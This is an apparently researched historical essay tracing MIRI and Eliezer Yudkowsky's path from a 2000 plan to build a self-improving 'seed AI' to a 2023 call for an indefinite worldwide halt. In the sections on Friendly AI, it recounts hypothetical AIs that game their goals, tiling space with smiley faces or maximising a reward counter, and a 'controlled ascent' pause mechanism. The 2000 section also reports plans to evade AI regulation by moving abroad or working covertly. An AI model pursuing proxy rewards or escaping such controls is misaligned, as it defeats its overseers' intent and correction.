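# From building Friendly AI first to calling for an indefinite halt

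## What changed, and the terms needed to follow it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that wants governments to stop the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its founders set it up in 2000 to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, according to the history section of a page on its website. On the same page, MIRI warns that the default outcome is now human extinction, and writes that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone works out how to make such systems safe.

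Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer, went from wanting to build Friendly AI first to calling for an indefinite halt. He was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Earlier that year, Yudkowsky had proposed such an institute in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) and set 2010 as the target date for smarter-than-human AI. The institute changed its name to MIRI in 2013. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, ran it from 2015 to 2023 and is now its president. He and Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions Over Fears AI Could Wipe Out* (2026), Soares has paid nothing into his retirement account for a decade, which would put his last payment at about 2016, years before MIRI called for a halt.

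MIRI's fullest account of its founding aim dates from its 2024 strategy update. There MIRI wrote that the founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Later accounts can tidy up the past, but documents from the time also show that the institute meant to build such an AI itself. When it gained charitable status in 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by creating a "seed AI", a program that repeatedly redesigns itself to become smarter. The institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 fit the 2024 account less well, because they show some early concern for the machine's goals. They gave the mission as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, according to Timelines' online chronology, *Timeline of Machine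 Intelligence Research Institute*.

The main turning points are these:

- 27 July 2000: Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute.
- Around 2003: the institute shifts its effort to the problem of making smarter-than-human AI safe.
- 30 January 2013: the institute becomes MIRI.
- December 2020: Soares writes that the research push MIRI began in 2017 has "largely failed".
- 1 April 2022: Yudkowsky announces a new strategy, "death with dignity", in a post that Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes as ostensibly an April Fool's joke.
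- 29 March 2023: Yudkowsky calls in TIME magazine for a worldwide stop to large AI training runs.
- Early 2024: MIRI announces that policy and public communication now come ahead of research.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish their book.

### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI's governance team, gives the example of a system that could take over the job of any human who works remotely.

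Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially every mental task. Barnett and Scher use a slightly stricter definition, which compares the AI with humanity as a whole in every strategically important activity, including economic, scientific and military ones. An AI that could outperform any individual physicist or general would meet the usual definition but might not meet theirs, because humanity also has numbers, factories and armies.

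MIRI expects the gap between AGI and superintelligence to be short. *The Problem*, an introduction to MIRI's position (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of the board game Go, where AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. Most work lacks Go's fixed rules and clear winner, so the example shows that a fast jump can happen but not how often it will. Barnett and Scher themselves list a rise from roughly human level to superhuman in under a decade among the assumptions a reader may dispute.

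The founders used "Singularity" narrowly, to mean the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and the upheaval they expected to follow, though the word has picked up many meanings since 2000. A blog post, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), reproduces the institute's explanation of the name. Just as physicists' models break down at the centre of a black hole, people's models of the future break down once that future contains minds smarter than theirs. The routes to such minds that the institute listed included AI, enhancing the human brain, and linking brains directly to computers.

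Those other routes belong to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, disease and fixed intelligence. The institute had early ties to the transhumanist movement, and Timelines records that it sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual event in 2004 and 2005. The idea persisted after the organisation turned against building AI. A footnote to the 2024 strategy update reports that Yudkowsky and Soares both think humanity should enhance its own intelligence first and leave the safety problem to the smarter people who result.

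That safety problem is now called alignment, which means making an AI's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. Yudkowsky's earlier term, from 2001, was "Friendly AI", meaning AI built so that its goals remain good for people. Alignment is hard partly because developers train today's models rather than writing their goals down as instructions. Training adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can yet read those numbers well enough to say what the model will pursue in a new situation.

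A frontier training run is the large computation that produces a model at or beyond the current limit of ability. The term matters because governments could find and count these runs. Barnett and Scher explain that chips are a convenient point of control because advanced training needs a great many of them, large collections are detectable, and few companies can make them. But they say this may not last, because better algorithms get the same result from fewer chips. A legal limit that covers every dangerous run today could miss one in a few years. In 2023, Yudkowsky proposed dealing with this by lowering the permitted amount of computing power as methods improved.

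### Pause, halt, ban and pacing

People who want AI development to go slower ask for quite different things, often in the same words.

- A pause stops work for a fixed time, or until developers meet a stated condition. The open letter that FLI (the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit) published in March 2023 asked laboratories to spend at least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.
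- An indefinite halt stops work with no end date, and lifts only when people understand how to go on safely. Yudkowsky's essay in TIME asked for a moratorium on large training runs that would be "indefinite and worldwide".
- A permanent ban forbids something for good. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an example from another field: its members undertake never to develop chemical weapons, and no advance in handling nerve gas safely would reopen the question.
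- Pacing slows or stages development while it continues. A law that made a company wait two months between finishing one model and training a larger one would be pacing.

"Moratorium" does not specify a length, since both the six-month letter and Yudkowsky's reply to it use the word. "Prohibit" is no clearer. In the title of Miotti (2026), *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, it could mean either a halt or a permanent ban. A pause can also be one stage of a halt. Barnett and Scher expect that the machinery for enforcing a long stop will not exist when governments want one, so they plan for a short pause first, perhaps by the United States alone if its lead over China is large enough, to allow time for an international agreement.

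The proposals differ in scope as much as in length. FLI stated in its letter that it was not asking for a pause on AI development in general. MIRI writes on one page of stopping AI development "altogether", but on its homepage it asks for a moratorium on the development of superintelligence. The research agenda is the better guide because it works out the details. It defines "the Halt" as a moratorium on dangerous AI development and deployment, and proposes that governments monitor only as much computing power as is needed to avoid the danger. In 2023, Yudkowsky was willing to consider one exception, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, but he would have dropped it at once if it complicated the law.

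MIRI wants an indefinite halt, not a permanent ban. Its 2024 strategy update says that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence, and its communications strategy from the same year repeats that MIRI wants humanity to build such systems once people know how to do so safely. The strategy update says a halt should last until humanity's understanding of these systems has changed drastically and developers can keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless people.

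Those are real conditions, but they are hard to check. A regulator can easily verify that six months have passed, but not that there is "justified confidence". MIRI concedes, in the footnote where it calls permanent abstention a tragedy, that regulators may struggle to tell when it has become safe to proceed. The halt could also be long. Yudkowsky guessed in 2023 that solving the safety problem could reasonably take thirty years or more, and Barnett and Scher allow for decades of dedicated research. So a halt designed to be temporary could still outlast many of the people who voted for it, and it would in effect be a permanent ban if no institution ever felt able to certify that the conditions held.

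### Three kinds of optimism

"Optimism about AI" runs together at least three beliefs, and a person can lose one of them without touching the others.

Optimism about the goal is the belief that superintelligence would be enormously good if it went well. Optimism about technology in general is the belief that new technology usually improves life and that societies should usually allow it. Optimism about getting there is the belief that today's people and institutions can build superintelligence safely.

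Suppose a hospital asks a surgeon to perform a heart transplant, and she refuses because she has never trained for the operation. She has no confidence that she and her team, as they are today, could do it without killing the patient. She still thinks the transplant, done properly, would give the patient twenty more years, and she will happily set a broken arm that afternoon. She would agree to do the transplant if she and her team were trained for it.

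The example also shows why advocates of a halt want laws. If the surgeon refuses to operate and an equally untrained colleague operates instead, her refusal doesn't protect the patient. The analogy is incomplete, because surgeons can learn from operations that go wrong, whereas Yudkowsky argues that a failure with superintelligence would leave no one alive to learn from it.

Other combinations are possible. Someone might trust the engineers completely and still think that a world run by machines that do what people ask would leave people with nothing worth doing. That person is optimistic about reaching the goal but not about the goal itself. Someone else might distrust most new technology, including pesticides and social media, but make an exception for AI that cures diseases.

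Optimism about getting there can concern either what researchers can discover in time or what institutions can manage. The latter is sometimes called civilisational competence, a society's ability to notice a danger, agree on it and act well before it arrives. Optimism about one can rise while optimism about the other falls. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the organisation had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to slow or halt AI development. Even so, the strategy update calls policy work very unlikely to save humanity, and MIRI chose it because every other plan looked worse.

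### What would count as an answer

The call for a halt could be read as abandoning the early optimism or as keeping it. It would clearly look like abandonment if its advocates now said that superintelligence would be bad for people even if it did exactly what its makers intended, opposed other powerful technologies on the same grounds, or attached conditions to the halt that no discovery could satisfy. They could also have abandoned the optimism without changing their minds about the goal. If the optimism was mainly confidence that a small group could build superintelligence soon and that it would turn out well, then someone who held that view and now expects the attempt to kill everyone has changed their mind about the outcome as well as the timing.

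Evidence that the advocates preserved their goal would include describing it in the same terms before and after the turn, setting conditions for resuming development that someone could in principle meet, and supporting other routes to the goal, such as enhancing human minds. Exceptions to the halt, such as one for biology, would also count, because someone who had turned against technology as a whole would have little reason to make them.

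Statements of affection for the future deserve some scepticism, because an organisation that hopes to persuade engineers as well as lawmakers has an obvious motive for insisting that it loves technology. In both of MIRI's 2024 strategy documents, the remark about tragedy appears in a footnote. It may have been an afterthought, or it could equally be a belief so familiar inside MIRI that nobody thought it needed arguing. The advocates' detailed proposals, and what they wrote before they called for a halt, are better evidence of their views than the placement of that remark.

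The comparison also has to start from their beliefs in 2000, which were less hopeful than the word "optimism" suggests. Yudkowsky's plan that year named nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) as the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and he wanted to build AI quickly because of that danger.

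## 2000: the plan to build superintelligence before 2010

The nanotechnology Yudkowsky feared in 2000 was molecule-sized machines that could assemble almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. It has little to do with the coatings and powders now called nanotechnology. The American engineer Eric Drexler had popularised the idea in the 1980s, along with its best-known danger, "grey goo", in which replicating machines escape and consume the living world. Yudkowsky thought a war fought with such machines was far more likely than an accident, and far more deadly.

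### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky based his argument in *The Plan to Singularity* on a forecast that nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world if nobody intervened. He expected powerful organisations to develop these weapons as fast as they could, try to keep everyone else from getting them, and turn at once to blackmail or attack. He believed that nanoweapons lacked the built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely. He thought most people on Earth would probably be casualties, and that there was a significant chance nobody would survive.

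He thought the existing state of the world could end only if people blew themselves up or invented better minds. So he defined the goal as the existence of at least one "transhuman", a being more intelligent than humans, with enough power to prevent catastrophe.

He chose AI as the route to superintelligence because of when he expected each technology to arrive. He estimated each date by assuming that progress continued at its current pace and that none of the other technologies came first. His estimates were about 2010 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI, and 2040 for uploading (copying a human mind into a computer). He thought money and programmers could speed up AI, while uploading was further behind and harder to speed up. His 2010 target was therefore a deadline set by nanotechnology, not a prediction of when AI would arrive, and he preferred 2005 because nanotechnology might come early.

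The plan's weak point was its forecast of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky admitted that he found it hard to picture how nanotechnology would lead to war, and that he could find no account of the stages the technology would go through or what it could do at each. His dates were guesses adjusted from other people's guesses. He gave a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, but nobody had built a molecular assembler by the end of 2020.

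An appendix on "navigation", his word for choosing between possible futures, gives a general method for calculating the value of an action by multiplying the probability of each future it might lead to by that future's worth, then adding the results. In his example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity. Another has a 20% chance of leading to war and a 45% chance of leading to the Singularity.

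He left the example there. If the Singularity is worth 1, war 0, and every other future some value x in between, the first action is worth 0.5 + 0.2x and the second 0.45 + 0.35x. The second is therefore better whenever x is more than one third. In those other futures neither event has happened yet, so x is roughly the chance that a world given more time will use it well. Yudkowsky expected a world without superintelligence to end in war, so his x was low. Someone who gave x a higher value could accept his whole method and choose delay.

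### From a programmer's tool to a seed AI

Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complicated for any single project with a realistic budget, so he planned to spread the work. Volunteers would write the core of the system, "Aicore", as open-source software, which anyone may read, use and improve. The first product would be a modest tool to help programmers write, debug and maintain code. By his figures, information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a partial saving would attract companies. An industry would grow around the free core, as one had around the Linux operating system, and its profits would pay for better versions.

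His best example of a self-improving program was Eurisko, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, which had shown promise in tasks from playing games to designing chips. He planned for later versions of Aicore to move closer to that kind of self-improvement, until a research team could build the seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers. He estimated that getting started would cost around $100,000, with $300,000 available to keep the project going for three years.

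Most of this plan lasted less than a year. Timelines records that on 1 September 2000, five weeks after the institute's founding, Yudkowsky marked large parts of it obsolete. He had revised his technical paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and now thought that a seed AI might need far fewer resources and that the AI industry might be unnecessary. Instead of working in the open, the institute now intended to have a private research team build the seed AI in three stages. The old plan remained as a fallback. The institute still began developing Flare, the old plan's proposed programming language, in July 2001, but cancelled it in 2003.

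The change made the project cheaper but weakened a safeguard. In the original plan, Yudkowsky relied on openness to protect the engineers from the institute's directors. If the board interfered with the AI, the staff could take the public code and set up elsewhere. He distrusted concentrated power, including his own, but he didn't think even a vote of the whole planet was the right way to settle the deep questions about the Singularity, because he regarded them as engineering questions. On a private team, the engineers would still be in charge, but fewer outsiders could see what they were doing.

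### Keeping governments out

In the section on opposition, Yudkowsky told supporters to be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI, or to "evade those regulations if they are successful". In 2023, by contrast, he proposed a worldwide moratorium.

He didn't expect a complete ban in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue, but he thought lesser laws might make the work inconvenient enough to force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He therefore thought the team should keep copies of its materials abroad. It should also be able to go underground if the work were banned completely, with contributors submitting encrypted code under hidden identities. Visible preparations to leave might also deter legislators by showing them that a ban would only send the industry overseas.

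Yudkowsky thought obscurity was the better defence. He had once planned to run the final program across the internet, but he dropped the idea mainly because such a public project would invite protest and regulation. He thought that if the Singularity could happen without ever becoming a matter of public policy, perhaps it should. He would let writers spare newcomers the most alarming details, but they mustn't state anything they didn't believe, and a reader who later learned the full story shouldn't feel deceived.

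Anyone drafting a treaty today could use these pages as a list of loopholes. A national ban fails if the team can move to another country, and almost no ban could be enforced anywhere against a few programmers with a rented computer. Barnett and Scher's chip controls could work only against projects much larger than the one Yudkowsky planned.

He also refused to suppress nanotechnology, although he expected it to lead inevitably to a short planetwide war. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a companion text published the same day, explains why under "Nonsuppression", the principle that supporters of the Singularity do not use coercion to stop other people developing a technology unless those people move against them first.

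He argued that if the democracies banned nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead. He accepted limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, but thought that declining to develop them during the Second World War could have let Hitler win. Among his allies, he saw that for every futurist who wanted AI and feared nanotechnology, another felt the reverse. If each side sabotaged the other, he thought, both technologies would pass to people with less foresight. He also expected fear to spread, so that a law against nanotechnology would make a law against AI more likely.

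Yudkowsky's last reason was humility: he thought human beings couldn't trust themselves to steer the future by choosing which technologies to forbid, and nanotechnology might be necessary for AI hardware. But a person who doubts his judgement too much to delay a technology has at least as much reason to doubt his judgement that the world needs a superintelligence by 2010, and a superintelligence would be harder to undo than a delay. Yudkowsky treated building as the default and assumed that only stopping needed a justification.

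### If nanotechnology came first

The deadline was tight enough that Yudkowsky planned for missing it. In that case, the first priority would be to keep some of humanity alive, probably in self-sustaining space stations, which he wanted people to design in advance. He reasoned that if intelligence survived anywhere in the solar system, someone would eventually write an AI.

His preferred fallback was to design a "brute-force" seed AI ahead of time and hold it until nanotechnology produced computers fast enough to run it. His model was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov by searching far more moves than any human could. Tiny devices might also enhance human brains, but devices that work safely inside a body are harder to make than weapons, so the weapons would probably arrive first. He also considered a time capsule of AI research to help the survivors of a nuclear war.

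He also imagined people who had watched scans of their own brains to learn to catch their rationalisations. Such people might be unusually hard to corrupt, but he gave only a "fringe probability" to any government or company handing them ultimate power.

### Would a smarter mind be a better one?

Yudkowsky planned how to build the seed AI in much more detail than he planned its purposes. It would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next", and he didn't think humanity could risk being picky about the kind of Singularity it got.

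Yudkowsky hoped for "Apotheosis", by which he meant endless growth in mind, intelligence and strength of personality for every human being, without death. He wrote that 150,000 people died every day and that he was working to stop that, along with child abuse, poverty, tyranny and every other misery he could name. He called this a hope and never promised it. He acknowledged that superintelligences might have "no particular reason to be fond of humanity" and might break people up for their atoms.

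Yudkowsky wrote that in such a case the superintelligences might be right, and that people clever enough to understand would agree and kill themselves. Elsewhere in the same text he considered what to do if every superintelligence was certain to exterminate humanity. He thought creating one might still be a goal worth sharing, because dying to make something better was less pointless than dying of old age. He much preferred Apotheosis, but he did not make human survival a condition of his support. MIRI's present case for a halt puts human survival first.

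This was based on Yudkowsky's belief that "intelligence is the essence of morality". He reasoned that a Neanderthal could not have followed a modern argument about ethics, and that almost everyone in the past, including himself five years earlier, would have got the deep questions wrong, so people alive now are probably wrong too. If humanity is too young to know what it ought to want, he thought, it should create a mind that can find out.

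That is a good reason to ask a smarter mind for moral advice, but it doesn't show that the mind would act on what it discovered. A con artist may understand a widow's loneliness better than her children do, and use that knowledge to empty her bank account. The argument also works only if there is a moral truth for the machine to find. Yudkowsky acknowledged that there might not be one, and said that in that case he would choose Apotheosis. A machine would have no reason to make the same choice unless someone had given it one.

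He was less sure by 19 April 2001, when he revised the *Principles*, a day after the institute released an early version of his *Creating Friendly AI*. In the revised text, he described his certainty that a superintelligent mind would be "super-ethical" in the past tense. He still called that probably true, but said it was now "unknown" whether its ethics would amount to kindness and love in any human sense. He gave up the belief, and the plan with it, over the next few years.

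### Acceleration or friendliness?

MIRI now says it was founded to accelerate AI, but the mission on its early tax forms was to create a "Friendly" AI. Timelines lists that wording under July 2000. The date when the forms were written explains the apparent conflict.

Charities file Form 990 after the year it describes, so even a return for 2000 would date from 2001 at the earliest. By then Yudkowsky was writing about Friendly AI. When he announced the institute's charitable status that spring, he listed Friendly AI among the subjects it studied and explained the term as "goal architectures for benevolence". The plan of January 2000 supports MIRI's version of the founding, and the wording on the tax form is better evidence of what the institute wanted a year later.

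At first, wanting Friendly AI was compatible with wanting it soon. In *Singularitarian FAQ*, an undated introduction to the movement from these years, Worley wrote that the Singularity would have a high chance of going wrong if it happened at once, because nobody had experience writing general intelligence, let alone Friendly AI. Yet the movement's aim was still to bring it about "as soon as possible and as safely as possible". Worley argued that the same research brought the Singularity closer and made it safer, and asked frightened readers not to obstruct the work. But a team can learn how to make a program more capable without learning how to give it good goals, and in that case the danger grows as the Singularity gets closer.

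### Bill Joy's proposal to give the technologies up

In April 2000 *Wired* published the opposite proposal, by Bill Joy, who had better credentials in the computer industry than anyone at the institute. He was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had worked on Berkeley Unix, and had helped to develop Java. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called for "relinquishment" of the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which for him included intelligent machines. He argued that humanity should limit the development of these technologies by limiting its pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

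His reason was that all three could produce things that copy themselves. An engineered germ or a replicating machine could keep multiplying after its release, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large facilities, whereas a small group might one day need only knowledge to cause destruction on the same scale. Joy had spent his career trying to make software reliable, without fully succeeding, and he doubted that engineers would do better with a robot species that might replace humans. He thought computers could be powerful enough for such robots by 2030.

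Joy rejected the alternatives. Drexler had suggested a nanotechnological immune system for the planet, but Joy feared it could attack the living world it was meant to protect. Escaping into space would abandon most of humanity, and the danger might follow the people who left.

Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to give up developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries, which was followed by an international convention in 1972. The precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme. Joy did recognise that compliance would be harder to check for technologies with huge commercial markets. Checking it would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, some loss of privacy and commercial secrecy, and engineers willing to report their employers.

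"I am not a Luddite," he wrote, and his work makes that easy to believe. He credited the Industrial Revolution with improving everyone's life and expected genetic engineering to treat most diseases. His essay shows that someone could call for a stop in 2000 while remaining hopeful about most technology. He went further than MIRI does now by also questioning whether near-immortality through machines was a desirable goal at all.

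Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, reported in July that Joy had taken his warning to the Aspen Institute and CNN. The public response was warmer than technology enthusiasts had expected. *Wired* printed 85 readers' replies, and *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a message to the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group, expressed disappointment that most were favourable.

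The philosopher Max More gave the Extropians' own answer in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits. If only the responsible countries stopped, they would disarm themselves, so he wanted open societies to move faster and develop defences. More also called relinquishment unethical, because people were dying every day of diseases that the technologies might cure. He wrote that relinquishment might not be the right choice even if it improved the odds of survival, since he valued knowledge and progress above mere survival. His disagreement with Joy was therefore partly about values, which evidence about risk could not have settled.

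Others objected to both the panic and the ban. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had started Joy worrying, thought the technologies were inevitable. He recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight (Kurzweil 2000). In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid recalled that futurists of the 1950s had promised a small nuclear power plant in every home while pessimists foresaw nuclear apocalypse. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they blamed such forecasts on tunnel vision, which ignores how society shapes a technology and so makes its path look unavoidable. The record on nanotechnology so far supports Brown and Duguid over Joy, who thought a breakthrough was likely within twenty years, and over Yudkowsky.

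### Distrust as a reason to hurry

Yudkowsky agreed with more of Joy's essay than the Extropians did. In the mailing-list message *Re: Bill Joy again*, Yudkowsky (2001) called the threats in the essay "more or less real" and the remedies "unworkable".

Joy and Yudkowsky both doubted that humanity could handle what it was about to invent. One of the rules in Yudkowsky's appendix was to assume that, in any large group of people, at least one will take the action you are worried about. Joy reasoned in much the same way and concluded that the dangerous knowledge should not exist, while Yudkowsky concluded that something wiser than people had to take charge before one of them acted. His plan to hurry depended on a low opinion of civilisation's competence, and he placed his confidence only in a few engineers and the conscience of a machine they had not yet built.

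So Yudkowsky's pessimism about humanity is older than his opposition to building AI. A halt also demands more cooperation from governments than the plan did. In 2000 he expected regulators to be a nuisance that a small team could outrun, but the moratorium he proposed in 2023 would need governments to work together worldwide, perhaps for decades.

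## 2001 to 2008: why Yudkowsky stopped trying to build it

Under the founding plan of 2000, the machine would work out morality for itself. About eighteen months later, Yudkowsky had written *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design for an AI whose makers would decide its goals in advance. His short answer to what "Friendly" meant in practice included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity".

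### Giving the machine a conscience

Most proposals for safe AI at the time relied on rules the machine could not break, like the laws in Isaac Asimov's stories that forbid robots to harm humans. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would get around any rule that depended on its being weak or misinformed, and that once an AI stopped wanting to be Friendly, its makers had already lost. So he wanted the AI to share their purpose. It would treat what they told it as evidence of what they meant, and try to find and correct their mistakes, even in its own source code.

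Sceptics often described an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and turns the whole Solar System into computers to do it. Yudkowsky replied that the story frightens people only because they can all tell that nobody wanted this. People have this knowledge, so a machine could in principle acquire it. This is a fair answer to those who say that "friendly" has no meaning. Most of the text deals with the separate problem of getting a machine to act on the knowledge.

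One of his safeguards, "controlled ascent", shows how detailed his plans were. The AI would count its improvements to itself. If it made 50,000 without a programmer checking them, the value it placed on further growth would drop from, say, +1,000 to −100, and it would call the programmers. At 51,000 the value would fall to −10,000, and the AI would go into stasis until they arrived. The pause had a stated condition for resuming, but it applied to only one machine, and Yudkowsky wanted it to be short enough that a less careful project could not get ahead.

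### Why he still wanted to hurry

Concern for Friendliness changed how Yudkowsky planned to build AI, but it didn't make him want to slow down. He wanted Friendly AI to arrive soon after computers became powerful enough to run it, mainly because he thought delay would make things worse as computing power got cheaper. Cheaper computing makes AI easier to build, because trial and error can replace insight, but it doesn't make Friendliness easier to achieve, because that takes understanding. He thought in 2001 that anyone brilliant enough to build an AI on the machines available would probably be brilliant enough to make it Friendly too. With much faster machines, a merely competent programmer might be able to build an AI but not make it Friendly, and eventually someone might create one by accident.

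He also guessed that Friendliness would take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI, so a careful team would lose little ground to a careless one. That would no longer hold if computing power became so abundant that blind search worked as well as design. In that case, he thought, humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred.

These arguments led him to reject both regulation and Joy's proposal to give the technology up. He didn't believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and that a court could also check. He compared such a law to one requiring well-organised code, because programmers who didn't understand the idea would produce code that only looked organised. MIRI has since conceded something similar about the conditions for lifting a halt. As for Joy's proposal, Yudkowsky objected to the word "we" in "we must relinquish".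 He argued, as he had about nanotechnology in 2000, that a ban would leave the work to whoever ignored it. He also expected cheaper computing to eventually bring AI within reach of a lone hacker in a basement. He said anyone who thought the world could turn away from computing should first test this by getting it to give up nuclear weapons. He preferred "selective support", which meant speeding up the technology you want to arrive first.

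He used an example to show how fear distorts such choices. One plan carries an unavoidable 20% risk of extinction. Another has a 95% chance of leading to a 90% risk and a supposed 5% chance of avoiding all risk. People may prefer the second because it offers a chance of escaping the risk entirely, although its total risk is 85.5% (0.95 × 0.9).

The sum is correct, but the conclusion depends on the 20%. If going ahead carried a risk above 85.5%, the long shot would be the better choice.

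### The flaw in the old design

Yudkowsky explained in a series of autobiographical blog posts how he changed his mind. The two most important appeared on 25 and 30 September 2008 (GreaterWrong, 2008).

In the first, *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he traced the change to a science fiction story he never finished. He had been writing about human intelligence and natural selection, which both produce clever designs but which he thought of as opposites. His story needed a third, a physical effect that forced a particular outcome without thinking or evolving. Comparing the three gave him the general idea of an "optimization process," meaning anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities.

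When Yudkowsky pictured a mind with goals, he could easily imagine it reflecting on those goals and realising that its programmers had meant something nicer. An optimization process needs no such reflection, only a model of what each action would lead to and a way of scoring the results. It picks the action *a* that maximises the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o*, where P is the probability of an outcome given the action and U is the outcome's score. Greater intelligence improves the estimates of P, but nothing in the formula makes U favour kinder outcomes.

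People revise what they want as they learn, so the formula does not describe every mind. But it undermines the founding assumption about intelligence and morality, because a machine could become extremely intelligent and still pursue whatever goals its makers gave it, including any they gave it by mistake.

Yudkowsky then re-examined the AI he had designed in 1997. He concluded that, insofar as the design made sense at all, the AI would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools: computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. This would have wiped out humanity and achieved nothing. In 2001 he had still recommended Friendliness as something to do "just to be sure".

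### A small target, and no marks for being the best

In the second post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he argued that safe designs for such a machine are a tiny fraction of all the possible ones. When he explained this to other would-be builders, they answered that he couldn't know their idea would fail. He compared this to asking how he could be sure they wouldn't win the lottery.

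Yudkowsky had already given examples of near misses in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Programmers who train an AI to make humans smile may get one that covers the Solar System with tiny smiley faces. If they reward it through a button that people press when they are pleased, it may devote the Solar System to storing an ever larger reward number. In both cases the programmers choose a goal that usually accompanies human happiness, and the AI pursues that goal instead of the happiness.

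One commenter on the 2008 post doubted that the future divides neatly into winning and losing, and expected a range of better and worse outcomes. The commenter pointed out that most ways of arranging the parts of a Boeing 747 don't fly either, but that this is of little use to someone planning a flight. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because engineers crashed many aircraft on the way to the 747. Still, it exposes a gap in the argument. People don't choose designs at random, so the share of possible designs that would work doesn't determine the chance of building one. That chance depends on how well people understand what they are doing, and in 2002 Yudkowsky decided that he didn't understand it well enough.

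Yudkowsky also stopped taking comfort in the thought that his project was the best available. He now saw that he was "not being graded on a curve" and that the best available project could still kill everyone. He compared his earlier self to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen but doesn't wear a seat belt, because his own death isn't quite real to him. Yudkowsky had grown up treating the future as indestructible, and even after he admitted that AI needed to be Friendly, he didn't really believe that the attempt could fail.

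He took from this the rule that you should not step forward until you know the ground is safe. Another reader objected that the same reasoning could have held up the water wheel, since there was some tiny chance that it would lead to humanity's downfall. That objection would be strong if Yudkowsky had been worried about a tiny chance, but he thought a builder who didn't know the rules would normally cause a disaster. His evidence for this consisted entirely of arguments and thought experiments, and nobody had a machine to test it on.

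### 2002, 2003 or 2005?

Accounts of the institute's change of direction give different years, mostly because they describe different events.

Yudkowsky dates his own realisation to late 2002. The LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, a guide to the autobiographical posts, puts the last step in 2003. MIRI says it turned to the safety problem at roughly the same time. The institute's public work fits 2005 better. That year, according to Timelines, it moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February and gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford and elsewhere, while Yudkowsky wrote his chapters for an academic book on global catastrophes.

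The 2002 date is also uncertain. Yudkowsky wrote that he wasn't sure what order the events came in, "let alone what year", and that people who were there had already corrected him once. In a comment under the second post, he said his old outlook lasted less than four months after he finished a paper called "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence". According to Timelines, he announced a draft of it on 7 April 2002, which would put the change no later than early August, unless he was counting from a later version. It is safest to say that he changed his mind during 2002 or soon after, and that the institute followed over the next few years.

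### "I'm not ready"

Yudkowsky concluded that he should halt his own project, but he did not call for a law requiring others to stop. He wrote that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready" and "I don't know how to do this yet".

Saying this hurt his standing in his field. Researchers who wanted to build AGI respected people who had working code, or who at least said they would start coding once they had the money. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was then the institute's director of research, replied that this wasn't so odd, because plenty of academics do the same thing and it is called theoretical research. Yudkowsky answered that those academics no longer expected to build an AGI. A harsher critic compared him to someone who plans to write the Great American Novel by thinking about it all his life. Another reader replied that this approach sounds a lot better if a bad novel could destroy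 the world.

Yudkowsky said in 2008 that his past failures had kept him from writing any code "as yet". He was working on theory and preparing for the possibility that someone else would have to take over from him. But he still intended the AI to be built. In April 2003 he told supporters that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and he hoped to write a book on rationality that would attract them. When the institute rewrote the mission on its tax forms in 2007, the new version still began with developing a safe, self-modifying AGI.

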